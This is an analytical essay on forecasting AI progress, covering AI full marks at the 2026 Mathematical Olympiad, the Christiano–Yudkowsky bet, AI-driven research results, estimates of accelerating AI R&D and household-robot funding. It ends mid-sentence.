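In July 2026, AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Chen's (2026) *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* says that RedNote used the lightest of the three models in its new family. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot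 AI, and all four scored the full 42 points.

| Contest | Best AI entries | Score | Needed for gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind | 28 | 29 |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 35 | 35 |
| 2026 | Huawei, RedNote | 42 | 29 |

The best score rose by one problem a year, but this is weak evidence of smooth progress because there are only three scores, the 2024 systems worked quite differently from the later ones, and the maximum score is 42. Without comparable scores from before 2024, AI Impacts' method can't show whether the silver medal was itself a jump.

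Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem uses a definition he fixed in advance. Problem 6 counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. In those two cases, problem 3 counts as the hardest.

In 2024 problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so the rule picks problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. AlphaProof did solve problem 6, which only five human contestants managed, so a rule based on human results would have counted 2024 as a success. The original rule still seems sensible, because machines can sometimes solve algebra problems through long, routine work. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 as a long, tedious analysis of cases, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide.

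Problem 6 in 2025 was a combinatorics problem, so it counts under the rule, and no AI solved it. No AI came close in 2022 or 2023, so the event Christiano gave a 4% chance didn't happen. AI solved every problem a year after his deadline.

### How much can one result settle?

The usual way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Yudkowsky gave 16% to AI winning gold by the end of 2025 and Christiano gave 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. If AI had missed gold, the ratio would have been 92% ÷ 84%, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour.

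| Forecast | Forecaster | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2024 | Christiano | 1%, then 2% | No |
| Gold by the end of 2025 | Christiano | Under 4%, then 8% | Yes |
| Gold by the end of 2025 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% | Yes |
| The same with a publicly released AI | Metaculus | About 8% | No |
| Hardest problem, 2022–2025 | Christiano | 4% | No |
| All six problems, if AI won gold by 2025 | Christiano | 20% | No |

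A factor of two is weak evidence. Both men thought gold was unlikely by 2025, and someone would need four or five independent results of this strength to move from even odds to 20 to 1. The ratio would have been at least four if Christiano had kept his original figure. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem, so we can't calculate a ratio for that forecast. Even if he had said 8%, the ratio would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 1.04 (96% ÷ 92%).

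Christiano published both forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to update much on the result. He expected the result to teach him more about AI than about Yudkowsky. He said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which doubles the odds.

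Christiano's early guess about the shortlist was much further off: he expected programs to solve about 10% of the non-geometry problems by late 2026. In 2025 AI solved four of the five contest problems that weren't pure geometry, and in 2026 it solved every contest problem. Christiano had said he'd given the guess almost no thought, and Yudkowsky offered no rival number, so the miss doesn't show which of them was the better forecaster. But it suggests that the gold medal wasn't just due to a lucky selection of problems, and that Christiano had underestimated how fast the whole field would progress.

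Other people did better than either of them. Soon after Christiano published the forecasts, someone opened a play-money market on the question, and one trader lowered the price from 58% to 40%. Another commenter believed most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Knowing the field may therefore have mattered more than having the right theory of takeoff.

One commenter, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, argued that an AI was much more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. On a set like the 2015 one, he wrote, a specialised AI might score 35 without being remotely able to solve problem 6, which was combinatorics. In 2025, two AI systems scored 35 and failed to solve problem 6, which was again a combinatorics problem.

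Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little because the 2025 problems were so uneven in difficulty. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five problems that AI solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The 2025 results could therefore show only that the limit of the best language models was somewhere between 25 and 50 on Chen's scale.

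Epoch AI saw real progress in reliability. Each company had only one submission per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Different things were also hard for the models than for people. Problem 1 was easy for humans, who could see that removing one line left a smaller version of the same picture, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra to show this.

If the 2025 contest had contained the usual two hard problems, both companies might have missed gold and Christiano would have won. The lack of a second hard problem also affected Epoch AI's forecast. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either show real creativity or solve problem 3 or problem 6. Language models then solved problem 3, which was unusually straightforward.

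But Epoch AI was comparing the medals with what AI could do in the spring of 2025, while the forecasters had made their predictions in 2021. In early 2022, an OpenAI theorem prover made news by solving two old Olympiad problems. AI had improved a lot since then, even if little of the progress happened in July 2025.

### From contest problems to research

AI soon moved from Olympiad problems to much harder mathematics. Just after the gold medals, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on a problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Litt listed obstacles such as long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards, but allowed that researchers might soon overcome some or all of them.

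The first of four major results came ten months later, in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work by a single agent. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge removed the need for an outside force, with a great deal of help from AI.

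In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations, so probably no efficient method exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Epoch AI had looked for this kind of creativity in the 2025 Olympiad and found none. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, 16 months after Litt's remark.

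Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, so they had presumably already tried the easy ideas. But very few people had tried to build machines that could do such research, so machine mathematics was neglected in the same sense as computer Go. The results are also a selected sample, because companies have more reason to announce their models' successes than their failures.

### Money, general models or trainable proofs?

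Sudden investment in a neglected field is a good explanation for the 2024 silver medal. DeepMind built AlphaProof only for mathematics. The later paper on it, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), has 39 authors, about twice as many people as DeepMind first put on AlphaGo.

The money also paid for a way to train an AI system to write proofs. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A second network then searched for proofs or disproofs, Lean checked them, and DeepMind trained the network on each success so that it could attempt harder problems. During the contest, AlphaProof kept training on variations of the actual problems until it found full solutions.

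The algorithm behind this training came from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. In 2021, Yudkowsky had suspected that theorem proving needed an equivalent of AlphaGo's key idea, and thought somebody might already have published it. He was largely right about both. But the method also needed a language model good enough to translate mathematics into Lean, because people had written very little in it. Money, general models and trainable proofs all contributed to the silver medal, so we can't tell from the 2024 result how much each one mattered.

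OpenAI's gold medal in 2025 is better evidence for general models. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a team of three spent two months on it, or six person-months, not counting what OpenAI had already put into the underlying model. The team used general reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and did not use Lean. Willison quotes Alexander Wei, one of the three, as saying they hadn't relied on a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* also describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its method as general, but the team's small size makes the claim fairly believable.

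Google put more work into mathematics. Luong and Lockhart write that their team started from a general model, then trained it on extra theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions and added tips for Olympiad problems. They thank about 50 people for supplying data and evaluations. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* points out that human contestants put far more effort into preparing for the contest. The special training may not have been essential. Epoch AI mentions a UCLA professor who claimed to have got gold-level performance from Google's public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by organising how it worked on the problems, without further training. Nobody had independently verified that claim when Epoch AI wrote.

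By 2026, AI models could reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) without special preparation. Huawei still entered an agent system optimised for competitions, which turned problems into formal statements and used outside tools for algebra and geometry (Zhong, 2026, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*). But Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, ran ordinary models on the same problems. Its report, *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, says that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that anyone can download, scored 30 points, one more than gold required. The run cost 12 cents, and a run with Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much.

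The best public models had scored below 40% in 2025, and a year later a cheap one scored 71% on a different set of problems. So public models reached gold about a year after the two experimental ones did. If the public models of 2026 benefited little from earlier work on the Olympiad, that work brought the gold medal forward by only about a year. The true figure could be larger, because Google may have trained its 2025 model partly on AlphaProof's output, as Epoch AI suggests, and other companies may have copied methods that worked.

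General models are also better at some subjects than others. The reinforcement learning that sped up progress in reasoning models from 2024 works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, and mathematics has an unusually large supply of these. That probably explains why models improved faster at mathematics than at most other subjects. Even when a computer can't check a proof, mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a valid one, which gives developers a clear training target.

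The research results of 2026 fit the same combination. Four breakthroughs in such different areas within seven months probably did not each depend on a separate surge of money into its own small field. Money still mattered, since hardly anyone could have paid for 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes in 2021. But most of it had gone into general models and the computers to run them, so a forecaster who followed only the budget for automated theorem proving would have missed it.

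## What happens to neglected fields when AI can do the research?

General models can also do research in fields that have hardly any researchers or funding. Many fields are neglected because specialists are scarce. They take years to train, and most can earn more elsewhere. But a company that already has the computers can start thousands of AI agents in a morning and move them to another subject the next day.

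The Navier–Stokes project gives an idea of the scale. Its 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is 880,000 hours in all, or 440 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Suppose a small field has employed 20 people for 25 years, a total of 500 person-years. If an agent's hour is worth as much as a researcher's, a project of that size would nearly double the field's total effort in four days. Under the logarithmic rule, that would produce

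log(940 ÷ 500) ÷ log(520 ÷ 500) ≈ 16

years of progress at the old rate.

This weakens Christiano's premise that money reaches every important technology gradually. Even if total spending on AI grows gradually, effort in one field can rise suddenly. Forecasters can tell from the industry's budgets how much research capacity exists, but not which field will get it next.

Progress could also jump in many fields together, because a single new model might become useful in a hundred of them at once. Averaging over many fields wouldn't smooth out these simultaneous jumps. But the owners of computing power will usually sell it to whoever pays most, so a field that nobody cares about may stay neglected.

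Even if many neglected fields advanced suddenly at the same time, the effect on the economy might be modest. If these fields together accounted for 5% of world output, and AI doubled their output within a year, world output would rise by 5%. That is more than a normal year's growth but far less than a doubling. The effect would be much larger if one of those fields contained an idea that greatly improved AI itself.

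### Video games and elliptic curves

In two cases from October 2026, AI made rapid progress in areas where only a few enthusiasts had worked. In one, hobbyists were working backward from finished video games to rebuild their source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers wrote. They use the code to find glitches, modify games or run them on other machines. In the strictest form of this work, the rebuilt code has to reproduce the original program byte for byte.

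Until recently, reverse-engineering even a moderately sized game took several volunteers years, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked these projects. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the administrator closed the site because AI had "broken" the community side of the work. Koebler describes the task as trivially easy for recent models. The administrator wrote, more cautiously, that AI speeds up the work significantly when people guide it and review the code. Some AI users had also started from projects that volunteers had partly finished. Nobody has published typical completion times, so we can't say how many years of progress this represents, but people were using ordinary AI subscriptions, so it evidently took no special investment in the field.

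The other case concerns the elliptic curves that many computers use for digital signatures. The American standards agency NIST published them in 2000. Each curve comes from a 20-byte number called a seed, which the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, that an NSA employee made the seeds by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateurs had tried to find the sentence, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty of about $12,000 for it.

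*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from a standard random-number generator, started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed this by writing a separate program that produced the same seeds. A 20-byte seed has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, so a match by chance is practically impossible. The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, which remains unexplained.

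Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so a program can try every possible starting time. The amateurs had enough computing power but lacked the right hypothesis. The problem was small, the approach had been neglected, and one fresh attempt solved it without thousands of agents. However, Anthropic chose to announce this success, and we don't know how many similar puzzles its models failed to solve.

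In both cases, everything the AI needed was already on a computer, and a program could check the result. Fast checking matters a great deal in a field with few experts. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 proposed answers a day, of which 1% are right. If a computer can check each one in a second, the field gets ten correct answers a day. If an expert needs a day to check each one, a field with 20 experts gets one correct answer every five days on average.

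The game projects show the same difference. A computer can check whether rebuilt code matches the original exactly, but it can't as easily check whether a port to a new machine plays well. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that people were rushing out ports that barely worked.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI agents could multiply the effort that goes into AI research, even though the field is far from neglected. The best evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

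Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. A year at that pace puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its old trend. This is a change in growth rate, far short of the ten-year jump that AI Impacts looks for.

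The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up also depends on which models outsiders can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. Including the unreleased models makes a faster trend much more likely.

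Outsiders also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR might have seen much stronger evidence than the public figures.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress sped up to 1.9 times the old rate, it would have reached only about 1.2 times without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

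Even people at the company may recognise such a change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a wide disagreement between observers who think AI research is on its way to full automation and others who see AI as an ordinary extension of the tools researchers already use. A 10% or even 40% rise in the rate of progress could fit the second view, but a doubling would be hard to reconcile with it.

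### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's ability depends on both its training compute and the algorithms that use it. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. To double overall progress, algorithms must then improve faster by a factor of

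(1 + s) ÷ s

This is 3 if algorithms had supplied half of the progress, and 2.5 if they had supplied two thirds.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a reason to choose the higher share. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders have usually guessed too high. Overestimating compute means crediting it with gains that came from algorithms. If algorithms had supplied 80% of earlier progress, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast.

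Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast with the same computing power then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour, but warns that it is very uncertain.

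Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But such reports are weak evidence, because people notice the tasks that AI has made faster and forget the ones it hasn't. Counting output has problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

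Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's figure of 80%. As AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased this computing power in proportion to the researchers' speedup, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is separate from computing power for experiments.

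Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast if labour rises tenfold and computing power stays the same, and ten times as fast if both rise tenfold. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra computers if AI hadn't made its researchers faster. It is clearer that a neglected field that receives thousands of AI agents but few computers for experiments will get much less than its share of the benefit.

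### Why ten thousand agents are not ten thousand years of work

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Giving every researcher nine colleagues would achieve less, because people would duplicate work and wait for one another, as they do in any rushed project.

This can greatly reduce the effect of a sudden surge. Suppose that useful effort rises only with the square root of the number of researchers working at the same time. In the small field described earlier, 20 people then do the work of about 4.5, and 10,000 agents do the work of 100. In 88 hours, the agents contribute 4.4 person-years of useful effort, which is about one year of progress for the human field instead of the 16 it seemed to be. The square root is only an illustration, and agents that think faster than people would do better, but the effect of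 a surge depends heavily on whether the work can be split up.

The computing power needed for experiments also limits research. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms have contributed more to recent progress, but researchers use computing power to find better ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes ideas that require many operations, for example to train a whole model, from ideas that require few operations but many chips at once, such as better ways to divide work among chips.

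Small experiments would ease this limit if their results also held for large models. AI agents could then test thousands of ideas with little compute. But if the best ideas work only at large scale, the agents will have to wait for a few expensive training runs. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies whether small-scale results carry over as a central disagreement in the debate over whether software alone could produce an extremely rapid takeoff.

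Other fields have slower steps than this, such as drug trials, and researchers in a field without data may have to build instruments first. The table applies Jones's model, in which slow tasks limit overall progress, to a field where people used to do everything. It assumes that AI now does 100 times as much per dollar as people on the tasks AI can do.

| Share of tasks AI does | Speed-up, moderate bottlenecks | Speed-up, strict bottlenecks |
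|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 28 times | 9 times |
| 99% | 84 times | 50 times |

With strict bottlenecks, no amount of work on one task can make up for too little on another. Both columns assume that the field puts the money it saves into its remaining tasks, which helps only if money can speed them up. AI that does half the work makes little difference, and most of the speedup comes from automating the last few tasks. A field could therefore change little for years while AI steadily improves, then speed up sharply once AI can do the tasks that were holding the field back. Its researchers might be able to predict this by tracking which tasks still need people.

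### When would progress jump?

A single increase in effort puts a field ahead of its old trend but doesn't permanently speed up its progress. Suppose a field's total effort had been growing by 10% a year, and AI multiplies its yearly effort by ten, after which effort grows at the same 10% rate. Under the logarithmic rule, the field is about six years ahead of its old trend after one year. Its lead eventually approaches 24 years, while its progress slows back to the old rate. Progress would stay faster only if AI's contribution kept growing, as Cotra argues for AI research.

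AI research can meet that condition more easily than other fields, because better AI supplies more research labour. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict that progress that would take many years at the current rate will happen within months. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and that doubling its efficiency doubles the research labour available. Each doubling in efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1.

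| r | Next doubling, if only labour matters | Next doubling, with fixed computing power for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 2.7 times as long |
| 1 | equally long | 1.4 times as long |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 0.97 times as long |

The last column uses Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, an unlimited number of doublings would in theory fit into about 20 months when only labour matters. With fixed computing power, they would take almost 15 years, though more chips would shorten that.

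Cotra writes that naively extrapolating METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These are reasons to take the faster scenarios seriously. But one year of faster progress isn't enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating, and Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public report.

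## How should past investment change a forecast?

Low past investment should widen the range of a forecast, because a field with few earlier attempts gives forecasters little to extrapolate from. It should raise the expected gain only if somebody is likely to spend much more. In the small field from the returns model, an ordinary year produces one year of progress and a $100 million project produces about 25 years. If the project has a 2% chance of going ahead, the expected progress is about 1.5 years, and a forecaster who predicted a jump would nearly always be wrong. If it has a 50% chance, the expected progress rises to 13 years.

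A forecaster can work through six steps:

1. Choose a measure that people are trying to improve, and name it in advance.
2. Estimate how much people have spent on the field so far and how much they spend each year. Count staff, data and computing power separately if money can't buy them quickly.
3. Estimate how far spending could rise within the forecast period.
4. Estimate the probability that somebody will spend that much.
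5. Ask how cheaply researchers can check results. Cheap checking lets new money turn into progress faster.
6. Ask whether one missing idea blocks progress. If so, give separate forecasts for a world where somebody finds it and a world where nobody does, because the average of the two may describe neither.

Naming the task in advance also largely answers the objection that people can redraw a field's boundary after a jump. Predicting investment is often harder than predicting technology. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* describes a failed forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025.

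### What does a lack of progress show?

Failure is weak evidence if few people have tried. Tom Davidson developed a way to calculate how weak in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which estimates when AGI will arrive. Suppose that, before anyone had tried, the first attempt at a problem had a 1 in X chance of success. In the simplest version of Davidson's model,

chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 ÷ (X + failures so far)

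If X is 10, three failures lower the chance from 10% to about 8%, while 90 failures lower it to 1%.

The answer depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson prefers to count percentage increases in total effort, because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI will take. Suppose a field has spent $1 million a year for 20 years without success, and a laboratory now plans to spend $100 million in one year. If X is 10 and each year is an attempt, the project has about a 3% chance of success. If each doubling of total spending is an attempt instead, the field has made about four attempts since its first year and the project adds about two and a half more, which gives it about a 16% chance.

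Davidson's own estimates show the same effect. He put the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 at 4% when he counted each calendar year as an attempt. His estimate rose to 8% when he instead counted increases in total research effort, because AI research had been growing faster than research in general, and to 15% when he counted increases in computing power.

The starting chance matters even more, and it is mostly guesswork. Laplace's rule of succession sets X at 2, but Davidson considered that far too optimistic for AGI and preferred a value between 100 and 1,000 when counting in years. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut first attempt at AGI, let alone give it a probability. The objection is weaker for a narrow task with a few identifiable projects, but even there some failures should count for little.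 If a problem needs a $50 million machine, ten failed $1 million projects provide almost no evidence about it.

### A worked example: household robots

Robots that can handle many kinds of objects without being programmed for each task are a useful current example. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports success rates of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks, but only 12% on household tasks. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, the household benchmark is BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 activities, and the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. The household score is the better one to forecast because it has more room to rise and the tasks are closer to what customers want. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, expect a large consumer market for a robot that can fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability,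 even at a price of around $20,000.

General-purpose robotics companies raised $1.9 billion in 2024 and were on course to raise $4.9 billion in 2025, according to *State of Robotics H1 2025* (2025), a report by the investment firm F-Prime. For 2026, the best starting point is funding for robotics as a whole, which F-Prime put at $22.1 billion in 2025 and which is set to reach $60.7 billion in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion*). But self-driving vehicles account for $16 billion of the 2026 total and only $0.9 billion of the 2025 total, according to F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026). Without them, funding roughly doubles.

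If general-purpose robotics kept pace, it will raise about $10 billion in 2026. If it also received a tenth of all robotics funding in 2022 and 2023, as it did in 2024, its total funding since 2022 will reach about $19 billion by the end of 2026, up from about $4 billion two years earlier. Over those two years, the total will have grown by a factor of 2.2 a year.

These figures are rough. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* puts robotics funding in 2025 at $27.6 billion, a quarter more than F-Prime's figure, even though F-Prime uses PitchBook's data. Companies also haven't spent everything they raised, and the totals leave out what firms such as Google and Tesla spend on their own robots.

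More money seems likely to come. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* reports that robotics start-ups raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier. Developers could also use much more computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* found that the largest manipulation models typically used about 1% as much training compute as the leading models in other areas. On its trend line, training compute for the largest manipulation models grows about 4.5-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase would equal about three years of growth.

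Data is harder to buy. Language models could learn from the internet, but no comparable store of robot experience exists. Eventual's *The limiting factor in physical AI isn't compute or architecture* quotes Kanishka Rao, who directs robotics at Google DeepMind, calling data from physical interaction the core of the problem. Checking results is also slow because a robot has to attempt the task, and the gap between the two benchmarks suggests that success in an easy simulation doesn't carry over to harder settings.

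The missing idea, if there is one, probably concerns transfer to new objects and places, which Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck. In February 2026 they found that robots could pick thousands of kinds of warehouse items with over 99% reliability. Robots could also fold laundry and tidy up in homes they hadn't seen before, but nobody had shown transfer for most other household tasks. Broad training seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with specialist models in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and the broadly trained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

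*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers and found that performance rises with data, model size and compute according to a power law. Each doubling of resources then brings the same proportional improvement, so it is reasonable to apply the logarithmic rule to the odds of success. Nobody has a long record of household scores, so the table uses two alternative assumptions, that the odds double or that they quadruple with each year of progress at the old rate. It counts 2026 as one such year.

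| Yearly funding in 2027 and 2028 | Progress over the two years, at the old rate | Score at the end of 2028 if odds double | Score if odds quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 0.3 years | 26% | 48% |
| $10 billion | 0.9 years | 35% | 67% |
| $30 billion | 1.8 years | 50% | 87% |
| $100 billion | 3.1 years | 71% | 98% |

Suppose a forecaster gives the four funding levels probabilities of 15%, 35%, 40% and 10%, and considers both rates equally likely. The median forecast is then about 50%, with an 80% chance of a score between 35% and 87%. The lower end should probably be nearer 20%, because transfer may depend on an idea that more funding wouldn't produce.

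Household robotics was a neglected field in 2023, but its funding is already rising so steeply that even $100 billion a year would put it only about one year ahead of trend. A forecaster should therefore no longer expect money alone to make the field jump ahead by ten years.

A score above 90% on the household benchmark by the end of 2027 would be surprising if funding stayed at or below $30 billion, since even the faster rate would bring it only to about 75%. A score still below 20% at the end of 2028, after two years at $30 billion, would also be surprising, and would suggest that something other than funding is limiting progress. Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* made a much bolder forecast, that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026. Going from 12.4% to 90% on the household benchmark would take six years at the slower rate and three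 at the faster one.

### How accurate have benchmark forecasts been?

Forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores fairly well in 2025. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted scores for the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

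| Measure | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
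| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by about ten points on average. The largest miss was on Cybench, partly, Epoch AI suspects, because some respondents didn't extend the existing trend. They also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

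Extending the trend didn't work as well for revenue. The more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. So even people who were unusually optimistic about AI underestimated its sales. On benchmarks, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted about as well as those who expected it later.

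We can infer little about neglected fields from these results, because developers were already working hard on software, computer use and mathematics. The forecasts also covered only one year, whereas the 2021 Olympiad forecasts covered four. The new survey in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* can't be fully scored until the year ends. But if METR is right about Anthropic's acceleration, extending the company's old trend would have given forecasts that were too low, and new tests such as ARC-AGI-3 had no trend to extend.

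A sensible forecast for a well-established benchmark starts from the trend and allows for errors of 10 to 20 points over a year. The range should be wider for a neglected field and depend explicitly on whether the field receives investment.

### From one field to takeoff

A jump in one field affects takeoff speed through the economy or through AI research. For the economy, a rough estimate is

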